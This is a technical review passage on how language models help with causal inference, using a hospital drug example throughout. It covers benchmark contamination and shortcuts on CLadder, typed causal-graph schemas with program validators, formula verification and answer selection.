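One example of the approach uses a personality questionnaire of 50 items that nearly 20,000 people answered. An agent may explain that a hidden variable in the resulting graph resembles conscientiousness, but should not name it as a confirmed trait. The example demonstrates the approach but does not test its accuracy, so it gives no evidence that graphs are better without a model.

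In practice, a model's guesses are harder to separate from other evidence than they seem. An agent's advice on which algorithm to use can matter more than many priors. On the same Win95pts records, the graph from the PC algorithm needed 72 edits and the one from GES needed 40. The agent may also suggest an order of events for a doctor to review, and a busy doctor may approve whatever it suggests. The model's guess would then be recorded in the graph as the doctor's judgment.

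Still, their criteria are useful to people who do use priors. A hospital can easily trace the model's influence by running the algorithm with and without the model's prior and listing every edge that differs. Approval matters most for directions that the data cannot determine, because more data of the same kind will not expose a mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to use a modest soft prior for whether an edge exists and to ask a doctor about each undetermined direction, providing the model's suggestion and its reason.

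### Proposing whole models for code to weigh

Another design uses the language model only to suggest possible mechanisms. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a program that works in a loop:

1. It fits each candidate model to the data so far and gives it a weight that depends on its fit and its number of parameters.
2. If even the best candidate predicts badly, it shows the language model the data and, where available, the existing candidates and their errors, and asks for new ones.
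3. It runs the experiment on which the candidates' predictions differ most, adds the result to the data and starts again.

Suppose the hospital has three candidates, in which the drug works only through bacterial load, only directly, or both ways. If their BIC scores are −500, −502 and −505, their weights are 88%, 12% and 1%. By default, all candidates start with equal prior weight, so the language model's confidence does not affect the result. Its proposals still do, because a mechanism that nobody proposes has a probability of zero. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) makes this explicit by defining the prior as the distribution of models that the language model generates. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) divides the work as Murphy does.

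Murphy tested the program with GPT-5.6 Luna. In one set of tasks, the program had 25 experiments to find the formula for the speed of a chemical reaction from seven inputs it could control. It predicted the results of new experiments more accurately than a method that combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas. It also beat GPT-5.6 Luna predicting directly from the same data, so the explicit models and the fitting by code contributed something beyond the choice of experiments.

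The program did not always outperform the evolutionary method. On a reaction that involved three mechanisms, the program's error after 15 experiments was 0.033 and the evolutionary method's was 0.750. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass. On a reaction with a less common law, the program settled on the wrong formula, and its error was 0.115, compared with 0.018 for the evolutionary method.

Careful weighting cannot make up for a poor set of candidate models. In one simulated example of a neuron whose ion channels open and close at random, models that allowed for the randomness had an error of 0.38, while models without it had an error of 7.41. Murphy's step for requesting new models addresses this problem only when the program detects that its predictions are bad.

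Murphy judges the program by how well it predicts new experiments, not by whether it found the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can predict the same results. The method assumes that whoever chooses an action relies only on recorded information. That holds when the program designs the experiments, but it would fail for the hospital's existing records if doctors prescribed the drug partly because of something they saw and never wrote down.

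## Answering causal questions without code

Suppose the hospital has settled on a causal graph and has the recovery rates from its records. It now only has to choose the right formula and do the arithmetic. Many people would paste the graph and the rates into a chat window and ask whether the drug works. A language model can answer without running a program, but researchers disagree about what a correct answer shows.

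### How CLadder makes a question

Much of the disagreement concerns CLadder, a 2023 benchmark that uses a program to write yes-or-no questions. The program picks a small causal graph of binary variables, a set of probabilities and a type of question. A causal engine then computes the answer, and a template turns the graph and the query into English, as *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes. One widely used set has 10,112 questions, which *CRAwDAD* (2025) divides by Pearl's three levels into 3,160 about seeing, 3,160 about doing and 3,792 about imagining.

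Here is a question about doing, in CLadder's style but set in the hospital:

```
Severity affects who gets the drug and who recovers.
The drug affects who recovers. Nothing else matters.
Mild cases:   70% recover without the drug, 80% with it.
Severe cases: 30% recover without the drug, 50% with it.
Of all patients, 40% are severe cases.
Will giving patients the drug raise the chance of recovery?
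```

Severity is a common cause of the drug and recovery, so the back-door formula applies:

1. If everyone took the drug, 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 68% would recover.
2. If nobody took it, 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 54% would recover.
3. The drug adds 14 percentage points, so the answer is yes.

The treatment could still look harmful in the raw records. If doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 64% of untreated patients.

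But the question asks only whether the effect is positive. The drug helps in both mild and severe cases, so the answer is yes whatever share of patients is severe. Someone who compared only the first two percentages would also answer correctly.

### Scores since 2023

The 2023 CLadder paper concluded that language models might be "far from reasoning reliably about causality". *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) reran CLadder's question generator to produce 9,866 new questions and tested old and new models on them. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right, barely better than guessing, and GPT-4 got 71.0%. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, got 81.4% when it answered straight away and 94.7% when it reasoned first.

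GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on CLadder's four published question sets. It scored highest on the set whose stories contradict common sense, so it was not just repeating familiar facts about the world.

Clarke and colleagues nevertheless doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. They think the models most likely saw CLadder questions in training and learned the generator's patterns. The questions have been public since 2023, more than 20 other evaluations have used them, and many repositories contain copies. Other researchers noticed that o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

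### Patterns in the questions

To show that such habits exist, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. They gave it the length of the question, the first, second and last percentages, which of these was larger, and whether phrases such as "increase" or "less likely" appeared. Without access to the graph, it answered 87% of the questions correctly.

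Some patterns are easy to see. For questions about an average effect, it is almost always enough to compare the first two percentages and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when it lists seven percentages. For questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one variable affects the other or if it does not.

Not all of these patterns are flaws. In a collider graph, neither of the two causes affects the other. Clarke and colleagues count reading this from the graph without using the numbers as a shortcut, but it is also the correct way to reason about a collider.

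They also fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on public CLadder questions, using only the final answers. Before training, the models scored between 52% and 64%. With 2,000 examples, all four passed 80%, and with 16,000 they passed 94%. A 3-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have learned from yes-or-no labels to do several steps of arithmetic without writing them out, so the questions must contain patterns that let a model score close to GPT-5.5. This experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 relies on those patterns.

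### Deleting what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues tried to settle this by deleting parts of the questions. Removing the background statement, the description of the graph or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the first percentage, the second or all of them lowered accuracy more, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers had expected it to fall to 50%, because the correct answer could no longer be calculated.

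But the remaining text still contains clues to the answer. Even without the first two lines of the hospital question, most readers would guess that sicker patients are more likely to get the drug and less likely to recover. The list of numbers is another clue because it gives a single share of severe cases for all patients, which is what the formula needs when severity is a common cause. If severity were a mediator, the formula would need one share for treated patients and another for untreated ones.

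The same applies when numbers are deleted. If the 70% is missing, the severe cases still suggest that the drug helps. If every number is missing, the story is still a clue because in some CLadder sets the effects run in a consistent direction across all the realistic stories, as Clarke and colleagues themselves describe. The collider-bias questions can be answered in full without numbers.

So 50% is the wrong baseline for the shortened questions. A better one would be an informed guesser's score, which could be estimated by training the random forest on those questions. The deletions do show that a model can score high on CLadder without using the graph it was given.

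Another experiment deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several tokens raised that to nearly 100%. A careful reasoner's answers would not change like this. But the experiment seems to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which scored 74.9% on this type of question, compared with 99.1% with reasoning. The results are therefore a good reason not to trust answers given without reasoning, but weaker evidence about answers given with it.

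### Where the models and the shortcuts part ways

If the models relied on the same patterns as the random forest, they should do best on the questions where those patterns work best. This can be checked against the table, which gives the percentage of correct answers Clarke and colleagues found for each question type.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
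|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Average effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Overall chance of an outcome | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Explaining away (two causes of one effect) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Effect through a mediator | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Effect not through a mediator | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
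| Whether to adjust for a variable | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |

Collider bias questions follow the simplest pattern in the benchmark, and the forest learned it perfectly. GPT-5.2 with reasoning got only 58.6% of these questions right, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 69.7%. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have done better on the easiest one. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, the forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0% right.

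These differences suggest that the reasoning models mostly work differently from the forest, but they do not rule out subtler patterns, which the fine-tuned models may have found. The large gain from reasoning also suggests that the models are not just recalling memorised associations, since recall should not need many intermediate steps.

Three models with reasoning scored 88.6%, 88.6% and 88.3% on questions about the effect on treated patients. These scores are puzzling because a crude comparison of two numbers gets almost all of them right. If the three models miss the same questions, the answer key may contain errors or follow a convention that a careful reader would not share. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) describes a formal checker that re-marks models' CLadder answers. The checker had to skip a few questions because the key's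 reference expressions had missing values.

### The conflict over CounterBench

Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that the skill does not transfer. CounterBench is a benchmark of 1,200 counterfactual questions, similar in design to CLadder but with abstract variable names. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, where guessing would give 50%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%, and the four fine-tuned models scored between 59.2% and 71.5%.

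These near-chance scores conflict with those in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), where six frontier models scored between 76.7% and 85.7% on CounterBench. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% there, but in Clarke and colleagues' test it scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it.

The low scores are suspiciously uniform. Clarke and colleagues tested everything from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, and every model without CLadder training scored within 2.2 points of 50%. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol relied entirely on shortcuts, it should be better than the 3-billion-parameter model at reading a short problem and adding a few products. It seems more likely that something in the set-up held all the scores down. Clarke and colleagues told the commercial models to answer in one word, which may have lowered their scores, and the two groups may have used different versions of the questions.

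CounterBench's answer key can't be random, since a forest trained on CLadder agrees with it 79% of the time. But the key may follow conventions that the two benchmarks share and that an untrained reader would not guess, such as what is being compared in "would be less likely". If surface features alone are enough to score 79%, a score of 84% on CounterBench is little evidence of causal reasoning either.

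Researchers could probably resolve the conflict by running the same model on the same CounterBench file with both prompts and publishing the full replies. An independent program should also recompute the answer key from the stated probabilities.

Researchers could test whether models use the graph at all by asking pairs of questions that differ only in the graph. For example, the hospital question could also state that doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. When severity affects who gets the drug, the answer is yes, as before. Changing one sentence so that the drug affects severity, while keeping every number the same, makes severity a mediator. The raw comparison of 58% with 64% then gives the total effect, and the answer becomes no. A classifier that ignores the graph must give both versions the same answer, so it would score exactly 50% on such pairs. Asking for the size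 of the effect instead of a yes or no would also make lucky answers rare.

Clarke and colleagues suggest either keeping a question generator and its questions private or always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the public questions. Training such a model takes little compute, and CLadder results are hard to interpret without its score.

### Reading a graph that the prompt supplies

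A model can't choose the right formula unless it reads the graph correctly. *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests graph reading alone, without probabilities. Its 2,808 questions cover 20 tasks, from counting variables to finding a valid adjustment set, on random graphs of 4 to 9 variables labelled with letters. GPT-4 answered 60.5% correctly, and the other five models about 40%.

The models did well on yes-or-no questions and badly when they had to list or count all the paths. For three of the six models, scores on the best and worst question formats differed by more than 35 points, so a benchmark with only yes-or-no questions, such as CLadder, may overstate their ability.

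Accuracy also depends on how the graph is written in the prompt. Sheth, Fatemi and Fritz (2024), in *CausalGraph2LLM*, asked more than 700,000 questions about parents, children, mediators and common causes, using seven ways of turning the same graph into text. Scores for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 varied by about 60% with the format. Mistral 7B, a small model, had an F1 of 0.21 on mediators when the graph was in JSON and 0.46 when it was in GraphML. A matrix of zeros and ones usually gave the worst results, although causal software often stores graphs that way.

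The test graphs included Insurance, with 27 variables, and Alarm, with 37. Models did better when the variables had meaningful names than when the names were random identifiers. Meaningful names help when the graph matches what the model learned in training, but the hospital's graph may not. A model that fills in arrows from its training could miss that the doctors deliberately left one out.

The models in these two studies are all at least two years old, and current ones would probably score much higher on graphs of nine variables. But a program computes the exact answer to every one of these questions, whatever the format.

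### Combining effects along a path

Longer paths require a model to combine several effects. Suppose the drug affects recovery only through bacterial load. It raises the chance of a low load from 30% to 80%, and a low load raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 80%. These effects are 0.5 and 0.4, so the drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, from 52% to 72%.

Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, turned this rule into a test. The test uses the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, here the chance that a patient would recover with the drug and would not recover without it. This probability equals the average effect if the drug never prevents a recovery. They proved that these probabilities multiply along a graph wherever all the influence passes through a single variable, provided there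 are no hidden common causes and no cause ever prevents its effect. If the drug also had a direct effect on recovery, the product above would no longer equal the total effect.

The rule allows two separate checks. A model's answers are valid if they match the truth and consistent if they agree with each other. Answers of 0.5 and 0.4 with a total of 0.3 are inconsistent, while 0.6 and 0.5 with a total of 0.3 are consistent but wrong. The hospital could check consistency on its own questions because this doesn't require knowing the truth.

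Maasch and colleagues tested seven models on a word problem about a candy party. For each effect, they drew 1,000 random situations and asked about each one five times, with the cause switched on and then off. A program calculated the effects from the yes-or-no replies, so the models did not have to do the final arithmetic. For every model except o1, an early reasoning model, errors still grew as the causal paths became more complex. The project page for *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* attributes the failures to misread relations, faulty logic, reasoning that stopped too early and poor handling of numbers. Because o1 solved the problem, Maasch and colleagues recommend testing newer models on larger graphs.

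Models also skip causal steps when they answer open-ended questions. *The Illusion of What If* gave six frontier models 220 questions about imagined changes to history, science and technology, and used another model to grade the explanations. Among the low-scoring answers, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

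### From three variables to thirty

For a question as small as the hospital example, a 2026 reasoning model will probably give the right answer, and a person can check its work in a minute. This may not hold for larger problems. Sheth and colleagues note that CLadder's graphs have only three or four variables, and none of the tests described here asked a model to compute the size of an effect without help on a graph as large as Alarm.

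The arithmetic grows quickly with the number of variables adjusted for. Adjusting for one yes-or-no variable means adding two products for each treatment value. Adjusting for ten means adding 1,024 products, which takes about 2,000 multiplications and additions. If a model got each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance of finishing without an error would be about 13%. Reading the graph also gets harder, because there are many more paths to check before choosing what to adjust for.

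Even on small problems, errors accumulate over a whole analysis. At GPT-5.5's 94.7% accuracy, the chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake is about one in three, if the errors are independent.

A model that can run code does not have to do the arithmetic in its text. If the model can't run code, the hospital could ask it which variables to adjust for and why. A doctor can compare the answer with the graph, and the hospital could then do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

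## Writing the graph as typed code and checking it

A program can choose the formula and do the arithmetic only if it can read the causal graph, so the graph has to be in a fixed format, or schema. The schema determines which mistakes the program can catch before it computes anything.

### A schema for variables and edges

This schema covers what the hospital has needed so far:

```
Variable
  name      text, unique
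  kind      yes_no | number | category
  unit      text, or none
  range     the values it may take
  time      day of measurement, counted from admission
  recorded  yes | no

Edge
  source    name of a declared variable
  target    name of a declared variable
  sign      + | - | unknown
  lag       days from source to target
  origin    model | document | data | expert
  evidence  a quotation, a data set or a person's name
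  status    proposed | supported | rejected
```

The hospital's graph then takes eight lines, leaving out the evidence:

```
severity   number  points          0 to 10    day 0   recorded
drug       yes_no  none            no, yes    day 1   recorded
load       number  million per ml  0 to 1000  day 8   recorded
recovery   yes_no  none            no, yes    day 30  recorded

severity -> drug       +   lag 1    document  supported
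drug     -> load       -   lag 7    document  supported
load     -> recovery   -   lag 22   document  supported
severity -> recovery   -   lag 30   model     proposed
```

The time field lets the graph represent feedback without a loop. If illness affects treatment and treatment affects later illness, the hospital declares severity on day 0 and severity on day 8 as two variables, and the arrows point forward in time.

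The origin and status fields keep a model's guess from being mistaken for a finding. A program can require a person's name before an edge proposed by a model becomes "supported". This implements the approval rule that Zheng and colleagues propose. *AgentCBO* (2026), a system that chooses experiments, has a language model fill in a similar record for each edge, with a cause, an effect and a confidence. It never shows the model the results of experiments, and a separate gate decides whether a new graph may replace the current one. Hiding the results makes the origin field more reliable, because they cannot have influenced the edges that the model proposed.

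Keeping rejected edges and every change of status also helps. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a program stores each change in a log that only grows, and rebuilds the graph by replaying the log. The program also stores the language model's replies, so a replay makes no new calls to the model. A hospital could use this to recover the exact graph behind a past decision, even if the model would propose different edges today.

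### What a program can reject

| Problem | Example | How the program finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown variable | age → recovery | nobody declared "age" |
| Loop | load → fever and fever → load, both on day 8 | it keeps removing variables with no incoming arrows, and gets stuck if there is a loop |
| Effect before cause | recovery → drug | day 30 comes after day 1 |
| Wrong lag | severity → drug, lag 8 | day 0 and day 1 are one day apart |
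| Wrong value or unit | do(severity = 40), or a laboratory file in thousands per ml | the range ends at 10, and the declared unit is millions |
| Duplicate | drug → load twice, once + and once − | the source and target match, and a person must settle the sign |
| Missing evidence | status "supported", evidence blank | the two fields conflict |
| Unanswerable query | the drug's effect on recovery, when unrecorded wealth affects both the drug and the load | no formula exists under this graph |

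The lag repeats information that the two dates already contain, which helps expose mistakes. For example, if a model proposes severity → drug with a lag of eight days, it has probably confused illness on admission with some other measurement. The loop check matters mainly for variables measured on the same day, since arrows that always run forward in time can't form a loop.

The same approach works for requests to run experiments. *ACED-Bench* (2026), the set of simulated greenhouses and bioreactors with hidden faults, gives each variable a name, a unit and permitted values. A fixed parser turns the model's free-text request into a typed query or rejects it.

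Every check in the table compares fields except the last, which requires the program to work out from the whole graph whether a formula exists. Only this check can stop a well-formed analysis.

### A false edge that passes every check

Suppose the hospital declares one more variable, hours of sleep on the second night, and a model extracts this edge from the ward report:

```
source    drug
target    sleep
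sign      +
lag       1
origin    document
evidence  "Treated patients slept longer." (ward report, sentence 5)
status    supported
```

Types guarantee that an edge has the right form, but not that it is true. Suppose a graph has an edge from a drug to sleep. The program declares both variables, the lag matches the dates, the graph has no loop, and the quotation appears word for word in the report. The drug may still have no effect on sleep, and doctors on the quietest ward may prescribe it most often. The ward then affects both who gets the drug and how well they sleep, and nobody declared it as a variable.

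A reader would notice that the quoted sentence reports only an association. A stricter program would catch this edge by asking a second model whether the sentence makes a causal claim. It would miss the same edge if the report's author had written that the drug made patients sleep longer.

Missing edges are harder still to check, because they have no record to inspect and the schema above has nowhere to store evidence that an edge is absent. One solution is to store a record, with a reason, for each pair of variables that someone has judged unconnected.

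### Writing the graph before answering

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, used a schema that does include missing edges. They worked with the Corr2Cause puzzles, whose answers depend on a whole Markov equivalence class. A partly directed graph (CPDAG) can represent such a class. Their method has two turns:

1. The model follows the PC algorithm's steps and fills in six fields: the variables, the connected pairs, the unconnected pairs with the variables that separate them, the colliders, the directed edges and the undirected edges. For some models, the software blocks any output that does not fit the schema.
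2. The model gets its own graph back and checks the claim against it.

With Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, this raised F1 from 77.5 to 86.5 out of 100, averaged over three runs. The baseline had the same kind of PC instructions but answered in one turn. The gain varied from 4 to 13 points between runs and was not statistically significant in the run where it was smallest. The gain also held when the researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the claims. Models with a strong baseline gained less; GPT-5.4-mini, for example, went from 85.4 to 88.6.

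An extra turn alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the model wrote its first-turn analysis as prose, F1 was 67.6, compared with 73.0 for the baseline and 86.4 for the typed graph in the same set of runs. The prose version produced 71 false yes answers, and the baseline produced 27.

When the software controlled the format, the model produced usable graphs more often, but those graphs were no more likely to be valid, which fits the example of the sleep edge. The share of puzzles with a usable graph rose from 74.5% to 97.2%. Among the usable graphs, 79.0% were valid CPDAGs with the control and 81.1% without it.

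Strict formats can also hurt performance. Forcing GPT-5.4-mini to fill in the schema cut its typical reasoning on the largest puzzles from about 5,000 tokens to 800, and its F1 fell to 74.7, well below the baseline. Telling the model to use the schema without enforcing it restored the score. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did equally well either way.

#### Does the model use its graph?

Sun and colleagues scrambled the graph's contents to test whether the second turn depends on it. Scrambling the connected pairs lowered F1 from 86.4 to 80.1, and scrambling all the edges lowered it to 74.3. The model could still read the original puzzle, which probably explains why the score did not fall further.

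Scrambling can produce a graph that no set of variables could have, so they also ran a test with a valid graph. They hid the puzzle and gave the model a different graph under which the correct answer was the opposite. The model's answer flipped in 173 of 192 cases, but in only 2 when they changed just the order of the graph's edges. When the model could also see the puzzle, it followed the substituted graph in only 28% of cases.

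When the model has no other information, it reads a graph faithfully, even if the graph is wrong for the problem. Most of its errors came from building the graph. On 128 test puzzles, replacing the model's graph with the correct one raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%, and the whole gain came from six puzzles where the model had produced no usable graph.

This makes a validating program a natural addition. Sun and colleagues' validator checks that the fields agree with each other and that the directed and undirected edges match a real equivalence class. In two full runs, the model produced a passing graph for 77% and 81% of the puzzles. In the second run, 98.4% of the passing graphs implied the right answer, so a program could have read the answers from them without a second turn. The validator does not compare the graph with the puzzle, though, so a consistent graph of the wrong system would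 still pass.

#### Spatial and family puzzles

Sun and colleagues also tested typed graphs on two other kinds of puzzle. StepGame describes where objects are relative to each other, and CLUTRR describes family relationships and asks how two people are related. In these tests, the second turn saw only the notes or graph from the first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Puzzle | Model | Direct answer | Prose notes | Typed graph | Correct graph supplied |
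|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGame | GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.7 | 70.6 | 83.1 | 94.2 |
| StepGame | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.4 | 19.4 | 71.4 | 98.1 |
| CLUTRR | GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.1 | 70.6 | 17.8 | 34.1 |
| CLUTRR | GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 55.0 | 22.2 | 34.1 |

On the spatial puzzles, typed graphs beat prose notes, but answering straight from the story beat both. On the family puzzles, typed graphs did far worse than prose, and even with the correct graph, the model got only 34% right. In most of its wrong answers with the correct graph, it said the two people were unrelated. It had the links but could not combine them, for example to get from "mother's brother" to "uncle". A schema seems to help when the answer can be read almost directly off the graph. Combining effects along a causal path takes more work, so it makes sense to leave it to a program.

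### Proving that two formulas agree

Once a program has the graph, it can also check a formula that a language model proposes. Comparing the formula with a reference answer character by character can reject correct formulas, because one causal quantity can be written in many ways. In the hospital's graph, P(recovery | do(drug), severity) equals P(recovery | drug, severity), since severity blocks the only back-door path.

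*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* describes DoVerifier, a program by He, Huang and colleagues that tests for such equalities. The program uses the three rules of do-calculus, Pearl's method for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. The rules allow dropping an observation, replacing an action with an observation, and dropping an action, each only if a d-separation test passes on the graph with certain arrows removed. DoVerifier starts from one expression and applies every rule that the graph allows, then repeats this on each result until it reaches the other expression or a limit on the number of steps.

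He and colleagues used it to re-mark the CLadder answers of four small models. The table gives the percentage of answers that each method counted as correct:

| Model | DoVerifier | GPT-4o as judge | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 94 | 80 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90 | 66 | 88 |
| Gemma 7B | 84 | 58 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 60 | 57 |

Exact matching missed more than a third of Mistral's correct answers. DoVerifier also scored 100% on over 10,000 artificial pairs, but this is weak evidence because every pair was equal by construction, so a program that always returned yes would have scored the same.

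In another experiment, a program sent the models messages about likely faults, such as conditioning on a mediator, and asked them to try again. Accuracy rose for all four models, most for Llama 3.1 8B (from 73% to 93%). He and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come simply from asking twice.

A proof of this kind holds only for the graph it uses, and the language model may have proposed that graph itself. If the model leaves out the edge severity → recovery, the raw rate P(recovery | drug) equals the adjusted formula under its graph, so DoVerifier would accept the answer that ignores confounding. He et al. warn that a verified expression has no practical validity unless the graph is accurate.

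### Picking one answer from many

People often try to get better answers from a language model by asking several times and taking the most frequent reply. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works badly for causal questions. One reason is that the samples share errors, as different prompts can when they agree. If the model tends to overlook a confounder, taking more samples only makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

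The other reason is that correct answers split the vote. Suppose the hospital asks which variables to adjust for, and four different sets are valid. If the model gives each valid set 15% of the time and wrongly answers "none" 40% of the time, "none" wins the vote even though 60% of the answers are valid. A perfect checker would need only one valid answer among the samples, and eight samples would include at least one 99.9% of the time.

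Their program, CALVER, has the model write each answer in six typed slots and gives a point for each slot that passes:

1. The graph is readable, and matches the supplied graph if there is one.
2. The query names the treatment and outcome that the question asked about.
3. The proposed strategy, such as an adjustment set, passes a d-separation test.
4. The derivation names a permitted operation in the right format.
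5. The stated result matches the program's own recalculation.
6. The final answer follows from the result.

CALVER returns the answer with the most points, or the earliest one if there is a tie. On questions from the graph-reading test CLEAR that ask for any one valid answer, it was right 42.1% of the time. Voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), a language model acting as judge, and the model's own confidence all scored between 27% and 31%. A version of CALVER that checked only the format scored 23.5%. With 32 samples from one model, CALVER rose to 57.9%, while voting leveled off at 32.5%.

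CALVER and the marking scheme apply the same test on these questions, so the comparison favours CALVER. The test also seems too lenient. As Vaidya and colleagues describe it, the strategy check removes the arrows out of the treatment and tests whether the proposed set then separates treatment from outcome. The back-door rule also excludes variables that the treatment affects, but this check does not, so it would let the hospital adjust for severity and bacterial load together and miss the drug's benefit. Vaidya and colleagues add that condition to a stricter certificate, which no wrong answer passed.

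Better evidence comes from tests where the model had to build the graph from a story and the marking used the true graph, which CALVER couldn't see. CALVER's accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 33.3% for voting, although only 34% of the graphs were exactly right. An answer can still be correct when its graph has a wrong edge, if the question doesn't depend on that edge. But CALVER scores each answer against the answer's own graph, so one that leaves out severity → recovery and adjusts for nothing can pass all six checks. Vaidya and colleagues point out that a single missing confounding edge can reverse a decision even when the graph's F1 score is nearly perfect.

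All the models in these tests date from 2024 and have 32 billion parameters or fewer. With a reliable graph, it is simpler to solve the question exactly from that graph. When the text described the causal links explicitly, extracting one graph and solving the question exactly gave 93% to 97% accuracy, compared with 82% to 84% for CALVER. The two methods were about even (84% and 86%) only with indirect narratives. A hospital whose doctors have agreed on a graph therefore has no reason to sample answers and choose among them.

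### Replaying a log of events

Some what-if questions concern one sequence of events, such as what would have happened to a patient if a nurse had not been on duty. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rovai, 2026) answers them from a log whose timestamped entries each add or remove a typed fact. The program copies the log up to the chosen moment, inserts the change and runs the same rules forward. The same log and change always give the same result, and a person can inspect every step. Someone still has to write the rules or provide a simulator, because the log contains only what happened.

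Rovai also proposes a shortcut that needs no rules. The program traces backwards from an event to every earlier event that shares an object with it, then to every earlier event that shares an object with those, and so on. If an object appears anywhere in that history, the event would not have happened without that object. This holds if the log includes every relevant event, events outside the object's reach do not depend on it, and removing the object does not cause new events. The third condition would often fail in a hospital, since an absent patient frees a bed for someone else.

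The shortcut can be wrong even when all three conditions hold, because its proof treats every earlier event that shares an object with a later one as necessary for it, which the conditions don't guarantee. For example, if a nurse took a patient's temperature on Monday and the patient recovered on Friday, the shortcut implies that the patient would not have recovered if the nurse hadn't taken the temperature.

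Rovai tested the approach on CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, using the exact record of each scene instead of the video. The program answered 99.9% of questions about what caused a collision. On counterfactual questions, the shortcut alone got 48.0% right, and adding a rule of thumb for new collisions raised this to 59.9%. ALOE, a model that learns from the videos, got 75.6%. Rovai's program also scored 100% on questions about a simulated village, but the answer key came from the program's own replay. Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.2% on the same questions, which mostly shows that a small model makes mistakes when following rules written in prose.

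*GroundEval* (2026), which tests agents against event logs, defines a cause more strictly. Two events count as cause and effect only if they share an identifier, such as a ticket number, fall within a set time of each other, and belong to types that someone has declared to be cause and effect. The last condition would exclude the nurse's thermometer. It also reintroduces a causal graph, as a list of which event types can affect which.

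### Graphs for agents that use tools

*CIVeX* (2026), also by Rovai, starts from the premise that an agent's tool call can be correct in form without being a valid intervention. For example, a request to change a patient's treatment can have every field correct even though nobody can work out its effect from the available records. The program turns each proposed action into a causal query on an agreed graph, checks whether the effect is identifiable and returns one of four verdicts, such as execute or reject. The verdict can be wrong if the agreed graph is wrong.

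*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies when a graph of how the parts of a system affect each other helps an agent. Suppose a shop's agent has often seen a payment update followed by a shipment. If something unobserved triggers both, updating the payment will not cause a shipment. Song and Cai prove that a model trained only to predict such sequences keeps a fixed error when it acts, however much data it has.

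Adding causal structure helped most in structured tool-use tasks, where the links between parts directly determine which actions are possible and what happens next. In conversations and stories, it helped when the prompt presented the relevant link in a form the agent could act on. A correct graph may therefore help little if the agent doesn't connect it to its decision.

Their program builds the graph from the agent's own actions, looking for responses that follow an action with a consistent direction and delay. Under the formal rule, it keeps an edge after a single match. For a system with 20 true edges, where an agent takes the relevant action in half the trials and detects 80% of the responses, their theorem implies that 15 trials per edge give at least a 95% chance of finding all 20.

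The theorem covers only true edges. If an unrelated event happens to match 5% of the time, the same rule has a 54% chance of keeping a false edge after 15 trials, and the chance grows with every further trial. Requiring three matches out of 15 would lower that 54% chance to about 4% while still keeping each true edge 97% of the time.

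## Computing effects in code

A program that can read the graph can also compute what an action would do. If the hospital has an equation for every variable, the program can simulate the action. If the hospital has only the graph and patient records, the program has to find a formula for the effect and estimate it from the records. Answering a question about one particular patient requires the equations and that patient's record.

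### Simulating an action

Suppose doctors choose a dose instead of simply giving the drug or withholding it, and recovery is a score. These equations describe the hospital:

```
severity = 5 + noise1
dose     = 2*severity + noise2
recovery = 60 + 1.5*dose - 5*severity + noise3
```

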